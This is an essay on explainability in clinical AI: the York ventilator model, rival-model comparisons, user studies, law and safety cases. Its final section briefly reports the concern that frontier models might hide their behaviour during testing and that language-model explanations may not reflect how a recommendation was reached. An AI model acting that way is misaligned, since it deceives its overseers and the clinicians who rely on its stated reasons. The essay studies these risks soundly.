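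This is a strong argument against explanations that imitate the model, as LIME's do, but a weaker one against counterfactuals. A counterfactual only claims that the model would give a certain output for a certain changed input. That claim leaves a great deal out, but it isn't wrong, and anyone can check it by running the model.

McDermid and colleagues reply that interpretable models are often less powerful, so developers must trade performance against explainability. If understanding the model is essential, developers may have to limit their choice of model. But in an automated car, they doubt that a driver would benefit from explanations on the road, so a more powerful model might be justified as long as investigators can explain its behaviour after an accident. Jia and colleagues add that even a simple type of model can be hard to understand when it has many features of different kinds.

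They also say that developers should prefer an interpretable model if it performs about as well as an opaque one. Their disagreement with Rudin is therefore mostly about how often complex models perform better, and how much performance is worth giving up for interpretability. The AI Airlock report calls it "a myth" that interpretability must reduce accuracy, but also acknowledges a continuing tension between performance and explainability. These claims are compatible, because interpretability may often reduce accuracy even if it doesn't have to.

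### How much better was the network?

The York team's own evidence for the trade-off comes from the ventilator data. In their original paper on the model, Jia and colleagues compared the convolutional network (CNN) with five other types of model.

| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 86% | 82% | 86% | 0.94 |
| Ordinary neural network | 85% | 84% | 76% | 0.76 |
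| Logistic regression | 82% | 78% | 84% | 0.83 |
| Support vector machine | 70% | 61% | 61% | 0.61 |
| Decision tree | 81% | 76% | 74% | 0.74 |
| Random forest | 87% | 90% | 77% | 0.77 |

The AUC (area under the ROC curve) is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random positive case than to a random negative one, with ties counting as half. The CNN is 11 points ahead of logistic regression, the best of the interpretable models, on AUC but only four points ahead on accuracy.

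There is something odd about the last two columns. For all five rivals, the AUC is within a point of the recall, while for the CNN it is eight points higher. This would happen if the team had scored the rivals on their yes/no outputs and the CNN on its probabilities. Say that a model answers "yes" for a share $a$ of the positive cases and "no" for a share $b$ of the negative ones. It then puts a random pair in the right order with probability $ab$, and ties when it gives both the same answer, so

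$$\text{AUC} = ab + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[a(1-b) + (1-a)b\big] = \frac{a+b}{2}.$$

That is also the recall averaged over the two classes. The table's recall figures seem to be such averages, because the F1 scores Jia and colleagues report for two of the other models don't fit the formula for a single class. For logistic regression, a precision of 78% and a recall of 84% should give an F1 score of 81%, but the paper reports 79%.

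Scoring yes/no outputs usually lowers the AUC because it discards the ranking. If a model gives 0.9 to a patient who will stay on the ventilator and 0.6 to one who is ready to come off, it ranks them correctly. But both scores are above 0.5, so they become the same yes/no answer, and the pair counts as only half correct.

Jia and colleagues don't say how they scored the rivals, but they seem to have calculated the rivals' AUCs from yes/no outputs and the CNN's from probabilities. Another York result supports this inference. The second deep network in the 2021 review had an accuracy of 87% and an AUC of at least 0.93, while the ordinary network here has an accuracy of 85% but an AUC of only 0.76. If this inference is right, the 11-point gap between the CNN and logistic regression compares two different measurements. The CNN's accuracy and recall are both 86%, so its AUC on yes/no outputs would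 be about 0.86, only three points above logistic regression. These figures don't show how logistic regression would do on probabilities.

The later safety paper repeats the comparison and reports 0.92 for the CNN and 0.83 for logistic regression. It doesn't report recall, so readers can't make the same check. The support vector machine's score rises from 0.61 to 0.83 without explanation, which suggests that the results for the CNN's competitors depend heavily on how the team set them up. The original paper describes extensive tuning of the CNN but no tuning of the other models.

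Alattal and colleagues' comparison may have the opposite bias. Their neural network has an AUC of 0.80, exactly the average of its 75% sensitivity and 85% specificity. Logistic regression has an AUC of 0.90, well above the average of its 78% sensitivity and 85% specificity, which are about as good as the network's. So neither study gives good evidence that a neural network was worth the loss of interpretability.

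### Do explanations improve clinicians' decisions?

If explanations made up for a model's opacity, clinicians should make better decisions with them than with the prediction alone. Many studies can't test this because they have no group that sees only the prediction. In a pilot by Alattal and colleagues, eight clinicians assessed ten synthetic patients, then saw the model's diagnosis with an explanation and a confidence level. They changed their diagnosis to match the model's in five of the six cases where they had disagreed, and their accuracy rose overall. But they also accepted the model's mistake about a high-risk patient, and the explanation may not have contributed to either the improvement or the mistake.

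Reviews suggest that this pilot is fairly typical in size. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) covers 31 evaluations in clinical decision support, most with fewer than 25 clinicians. Explanations generally increased trust and confidence but often made the task more mentally demanding. More trust is an improvement only if the model is reliable. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) examines how researchers evaluated explanations in 82 user studies. It does not assess whether the explanations improved decisions.

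The best estimate of the average effect comes from a meta-analysis of 27 articles on classification tasks in many fields, Haag's *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026). People given a prediction with an explanation did better than people with no help. In data from 7,706 participants, they did only slightly better than people who saw the prediction alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains. Haag also found no significant difference between feature scores, counterfactuals and example-based explanations. This gives some reason to doubt a table that assigns different methods to different people, although an average over all users could hide a method that helps experts and hurts beginners.

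Xu, Duhaime and colleagues did find differences of this kind in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025; final version in *Nature Medicine*, August 2026), an experiment on skin disease with 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026), participants saw a prediction with either a confidence level or one of three explanations: similar images, a heat map, or text from a language model. Every type of explanation made lay people more accurate, largely because they deferred to the model. The written explanations made them more confident even when the model was wrong. Clinicians were better at resisting wrong advice and did best with no explanation.

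Specialists may respond differently. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) compared the diagnoses of 76 participants with and without explanations of the model's predictions. Participants were more accurate with explanations (p = 0.013), and the improvement was unrelated to their experience. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they tested different clinicians, tasks and explanations. Together they support the York paper's premise that the audience matters, but not the assumption that an expert user always needs a local explanation.

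In the skin-disease experiment, people relied more on the model when they saw an explanation before they had formed their own view. In the York table, clinicians receive the explanation with the decision, but it may be safer to have them commit to a first diagnosis before the system shows them anything.

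## Why an explanation is not a justification, and what it adds to a safety case

A clinician may understand exactly why a model made a prediction and still have no good reason to act on it. McDermid and colleagues explain this with a distinction from philosophy. A descriptive explanation gives an account of how something came about. A normative explanation gives good reasons for a belief, decision or action, and so can justify it to the people it affects. They hold that explanation methods provide only descriptions. Applied to the ventilator model, their argument runs as follows:

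1. An explanation method shows that a feature carried weight. DeepLIFT, for instance, gave the Richmond sedation scale a high score.
2. The feature has that weight because it helped the network produce the right answers in training.
3. People decided what training would reward. They chose the patients, what counted as a right answer, and which errors to accept.
4. So anyone who asks why the network *should* rely on sedation needs reasons from those people, which no explanation method supplies.

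The last step is slightly too strong, because some of the reasons come from medicine. Sedated patients are often not ready to breathe on their own, which would be a good reason to use the feature no matter who built the network. But that reason still comes from outside the explanation method.

The same description of a model can lead to opposite verdicts on it. In a well-known case, a model of pneumonia risk treated asthma as protective because hospitals gave asthmatic patients intensive care and more of them survived. Many writers call this a dangerous error. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, quote the ethicist Alex John London's reply that the model may be right about the risk of death *given standard care*. Whether it is faulty depends on what the hospital wants to predict.

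### The patients the York team left out

The York team chose to train the ventilator network without patients whose extubation (removal of the breathing tube) had failed. If clinicians had removed a patient's tube too early, including that record would train the network to classify patients as ready for extubation when they are not.

That is a sensible reason to exclude these patients, but there is also a reason to include them. The safety requirement is that the model's predictions of readiness are timely, and a premature prediction could cause a failed extubation. The team could have labelled these patients "not ready", although that would be wrong for anyone whose extubation failed for an unrelated reason. If the test set also excludes them, the accuracy figures don't measure how the network performs on such patients.

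DeepLIFT can't settle this, because it would simply describe whichever network the team trained. Influence functions look more promising, since they are about the training data. They estimate how the loss $L$ (the penalty for a poor prediction) on a test case would change if one training case $z$ counted for slightly more:

$$I(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}})^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

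Here $\nabla_\theta L$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the network's parameters, and $H$ measures how sharply the training loss curves. For a model with one parameter, a slope of 0.5 for the test case and −0.4 for the training case, and a curvature of 2, the influence is $-0.5 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times (-0.4) = 0.1$. Giving the training case more weight would increase the loss on the test case, so the training case counts as harmful.

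A training case is "harmful" here if it makes the model's prediction for the test patient match the recorded answer less closely. With the usual loss for a yes/no model, reversing that recorded answer reverses the sign of the slope, so every harmful training case becomes helpful. Someone therefore still has to decide whether the recorded answer is right.

The finding that led to the exclusion, that some of these patients were among the most harmful training cases, also came from a single test patient. Jia and colleagues picked this patient at random from those for whom the networks trained with and without the group disagreed. When two yes/no predictions disagree, exactly one is right, and for this patient the network trained without the group was right. But including the group changed overall accuracy only slightly, so the network trained with it was probably right for other patients. Analysing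 one of them might have supported keeping the group.

### Can people trust a model that nobody can explain?

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, also separate explanation from justification, but they go further, arguing that people can trust a reliable and justifiable model even if nobody can explain it.

They distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. A man who gives blood only to get a free test for an infection has a motivating reason but not a good normative one, because his doctor could test him without putting anyone else at risk. Babic and colleagues say that methods such as LIME and SHAP are supposed to provide something like a motivating reason but don't. In their view, a patient low in the queue for a kidney deserves a justification for how the hospital distributes benefits and harms.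 They compare this to an appeal court, which reviews the reasons a trial judge gave without investigating what really moved the judge.

Blackman and Veerapen's main evidence that trust doesn't require understanding is paracetamol, which people trust because of clinical trials and the institutions that oversee them, even though nobody fully understands how it works. They quote the objection that trial results carry over to new settings better for drugs than for models. A model for detecting diabetic eye disease surpassed experts during training, but poor lighting in a hospital in Thailand then made many images ungradable. They reply that this is a problem with the algorithm and its training data, which open development practices can reveal. Their reply seems right but incomplete. A hospital that knew the training photographs were well lit could have tested the model in its own clinics, but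 somebody has to suspect that lighting matters. An explanation can reveal a dependence that nobody suspected, as with the snow behind the huskies.

Babic and colleagues also argue that understanding isn't *sufficient* for trust. They imagine a simple, transparent rule for allocating organs that is fair except that it cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if they drive a red sports car. Anyone who understood the rule would stop trusting it. The example supports their point, but it also shows why understanding is useful, because people can object to the penalty when they can read the rule. In an opaque model, the penalty might go unnoticed until someone happened to compare outcomes by type of car. Babic and colleagues concede in a footnote that understanding can be enough for distrust.

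Justifications also depend on facts. In another of their examples, a hospital treats the sickest flu patients first and ends up refusing Black patients four times as often as White patients. The policy may be defensible if the White patients really were sicker, but much less so if the hospital's measure of sickness missed illness in Black patients. To find out which is true, the hospital needs a description of what happened, although error rates for each group might be more useful than feature scores.

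The disagreement with the York paper is therefore fairly narrow. A clinical trial in which patients came off the ventilator sooner, without an increase in failed extubations, would be a better reason to use the model than any chart of feature importance. But before such a trial, someone has to decide whether the model is safe enough to try on patients, and an explanation may reveal a reason not to.

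### No consensus in medicine

Blackman and Veerapen reviewed 34 publications that argue for or against requiring explainability in clinical AI. They found no consensus and no trend over time. One camp follows London in putting accuracy first. The other follows the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who wants to add explicability to the four traditional principles of medical ethics (autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice).

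They conclude that the arguments rule out using opaque models to make decisions autonomously, but not using them to advise a clinician. Doctors already treat illnesses with no known cause, and about half the recommendations in clinical guidelines rest on expert opinion alone. A clinician can take a model's output as one consideration among several, then justify the whole decision to the patient.

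This view fits the York argument well because it makes a person responsible for the justification, but it is weaker when the clinician has little other evidence. Some writers in the review worry that doctors will follow an opaque model to avoid blame, or will be unable to defend themselves in court after following it when it was wrong. Blackman and Veerapen answer that the legal question is whether the doctor's decision process was reasonable, and that good decisions can have bad outcomes. But if a doctor knows only the model's average accuracy, it is hard to judge how much weight they should reasonably give to an output that conflicts with their own diagnosis.

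They also argue mathematically that the best explainable model can't outperform the best model overall, because explainable models are a subset of all models. This is true, but a hospital chooses among models that someone has trained, and the best of those may well be explainable. The argument also doesn't apply to post-hoc explanations, which leave the model unchanged.

### What the law gives someone who challenges a decision

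The law mostly entitles people to a description. Loredan (2026), in *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design*, calls the right to an explanation under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) fundamental but controversial. It is controversial partly because the regulation mentions such a right explicitly only in a non-binding recital. The binding text gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions.

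The European Court of Justice has since made this more concrete in two recent decisions, which Bauer, Gill and colleagues (2025) use in *Explaining Explainability* to explore what the law requires of credit scoring. In its 2025 judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to a person's data. Providing a complex formula is not enough. The company may be able to meet the requirement by telling the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

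Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of individual decisions. *Enlightenment 4.0*, by Hospes, Müller and colleagues (2025), is about this article. As adopted in 2024, the article covers decisions that significantly affect someone and rely on certain high-risk systems. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Such an explanation covers more than the model, so it comes a little closer to giving reasons.

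In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 sets safeguards for significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement. The organisation must give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. If a clinician genuinely weighs the ventilator model's score against other evidence, these safeguards probably don't apply.

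Different legal duties require explanations with different properties, and current methods do not fully meet these requirements. They are particularly weak at showing that an explanation is correct and at estimating how much confidence it deserves. A loan applicant who receives an incorrect explanation may dispute the wrong fact on appeal.

### Explanations as evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a given setting. Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 after the Windscale reactor fire, and other industries followed after disasters of their own. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that there is little robust evidence of how well safety cases work. They can also become a paperwork exercise, a danger that a review highlighted after the Royal Air Force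 lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006.

McDermid and colleagues propose two roles for explanations in a safety case. Before deployment, explanations could help justify the choice of model and the quality of the data to a regulator. During use, people could use local explanations of critical predictions to update the safety case's assumptions and their confidence in it. For example, a hospital's safety case might include the assumption that the ventilator model relies mainly on sedation and breathing trials. If the explanations for a month's patients gave most weight to the oxygen setting, the hospital would have a reason to review that assumption.

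McDermid, Jia, Porter and Habli doubt that assurance of machine learning will ever be as rigorous as assurance of conventional software, so they expect that explainability may come to play a larger part. Their proposal makes good use of explanations as descriptions, because people state and defend the claims in a safety case, and an explanation only has to support or undermine one of them.

### The ventilator model's partial safety argument

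Jia and colleagues tried this on the ventilator model. Their top claim is that the model meets its requirement for timely predictions, and they divide that claim into claims about each phase of development.

| Claim | Evidence | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| The data are relevant, complete, accurate, balanced and in the right format | None presented | The whole argument |
| The choice of algorithm weighs performance against explainability | Comparison with other models | – |
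| Training reflects the safety requirement | Influence functions | Other evidence, such as reasons for the training settings |
| The software is correct and gives repeatable results | None presented | The whole argument |
| The model performs well | Area under the ROC curve | – |
| The model is robust | Counterfactuals for one patient | Results for many more patients |
| The model relies on clinically valid associations | DeepLIFT scores, medical literature, clinicians' opinions | – |

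Explanation methods support three of the seven claims. Under the claim about data, a developer would have to defend most of the choices that McDermid and colleagues say need human reasons. Jia and colleagues leave that claim undeveloped and refer readers to their earlier paper for why they selected the data they did. Two of the claims without gaps rely on performance, and they are less secure than they look because of the doubts about how the team scored the competing models.

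Examining more patients would not be enough to support the robustness claim. A model is robust if an input has to change a lot before the prediction does. The team took the 78-year-old patient's counterfactuals, each with at least five changes, to show robustness for her. But the program may have missed a closer counterfactual, and a robustness claim needs a guarantee that none exists. Jia and colleagues mention formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check properties such as robustness. Some formal verification tools can handle networks with millions of neurons, and such a tool might provide the guarantee.

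Even a large distance isn't always good, because some changes in a patient, such as waking up and passing a breathing trial, probably ought to change the prediction. Clinicians would have to say which changes should alter the prediction before anyone could interpret a robustness score.

The evidence for clinical validity is better. The five highest-scoring features were sedation, oxygen concentration, ventilator mode and two measures of airway pressure. Clinicians consider all of these, and several correspond to items on a published checklist for taking patients off ventilators. However, the network learned from records of what clinicians did, so we would expect it to agree with clinical practice even if that practice were mistaken. The test would also have been more demanding if the team had said beforehand which scores would count as a failure.

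Jia and colleagues conclude that explanation methods are valuable but can't assure safety by themselves. They say their evidence does not justify using the model on patients, and that clinical trials will often be needed. They also accept that the methods only describe the model, and they leave clinicians to judge whether the described behaviour is acceptable.

### From single-purpose models to systems that explain themselves

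Habli, Jia, McDermid and colleagues later put safety cases for AI into a wider structure, the "balanced, integrated and grounded" (BIG) argument. Its four parts cover the ethics of using the system, the safety of the whole system, single-purpose models, and general-purpose models. Explainability has a modest place in the argument. In the ethics part, it is part of transparency, which supports principles such as justice and human autonomy. In the part on single-purpose models, it is one concern alongside performance, robustness and data quality.

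In one of their examples, a team found and reduced a hazard without using an explanation method. A model for treating sepsis recommended sudden large changes in the dose of a blood-pressure drug in 35% of cases, while clinicians had made such changes in 3% of the same cases. The team added a penalty for large changes, gave the model information about relative changes in dose, and retrained it. The model then recommended sudden large changes in 8% of cases. The team had found the hazard by counting the model's recommendations, and had used their clinical knowledge to recognise it as a hazard.

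Habli and colleagues use terms less strictly than the 2021 paper does. They take a table from work on a robot that helps people dress, and it lists "providing justification for a course of action adopted" under explainability and transparency. McDermid and colleagues had said that explanation methods can't provide such a justification. The two statements are compatible if a person writes the justification in advance, but a reader could easily take the table to mean that the robot's own account is enough.

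In the part on general-purpose models, such as large language models, the top claim is that the model's capabilities do not cause unacceptable outcomes. Developers can support this claim by showing that the model lacks a dangerous capability or that controls reduce the risk. The evidence comes mainly from capability tests, independent audits and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Feature scores and counterfactuals don't appear in this part. The 2021 framework was for models that classify inputs or predict numbers, whose explanations can refer to a fixed list of features. A general-purpose model has no such list, and its developers often don't specify what people will use it for.

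Language models, however, can produce explanations in words, which complicates the distinction between description and justification. A model might recommend keeping a patient on the ventilator "because she is still heavily sedated". This looks like a good medical reason, but it may have had nothing to do with how the model arrived at its recommendation. Habli and colleagues warn that language models produce plausible falsehoods, and that frontier models might hide their behaviour during testing. They suggest assessing explanations by the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims for cooperative communication, which concern quantity, quality, relevance and manner. A fluent explanation can easily satisfy the maxim of manner, which is about clarity, while breaking the maxim of quality, which is about truth.

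How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. On Babic and colleagues' view, a clinician could assess the stated reason on its merits, as an appeal court would. A good reason is not enough for a safety case, which includes claims about how the system will behave with future patients. An assessor could edit the sedation score in many patients' records and check whether the recommendations change. If they never do, sedation may still be a good reason to keep those patients on the ventilator, but the model's explanations are no evidence of what it will recommend for the next patient.
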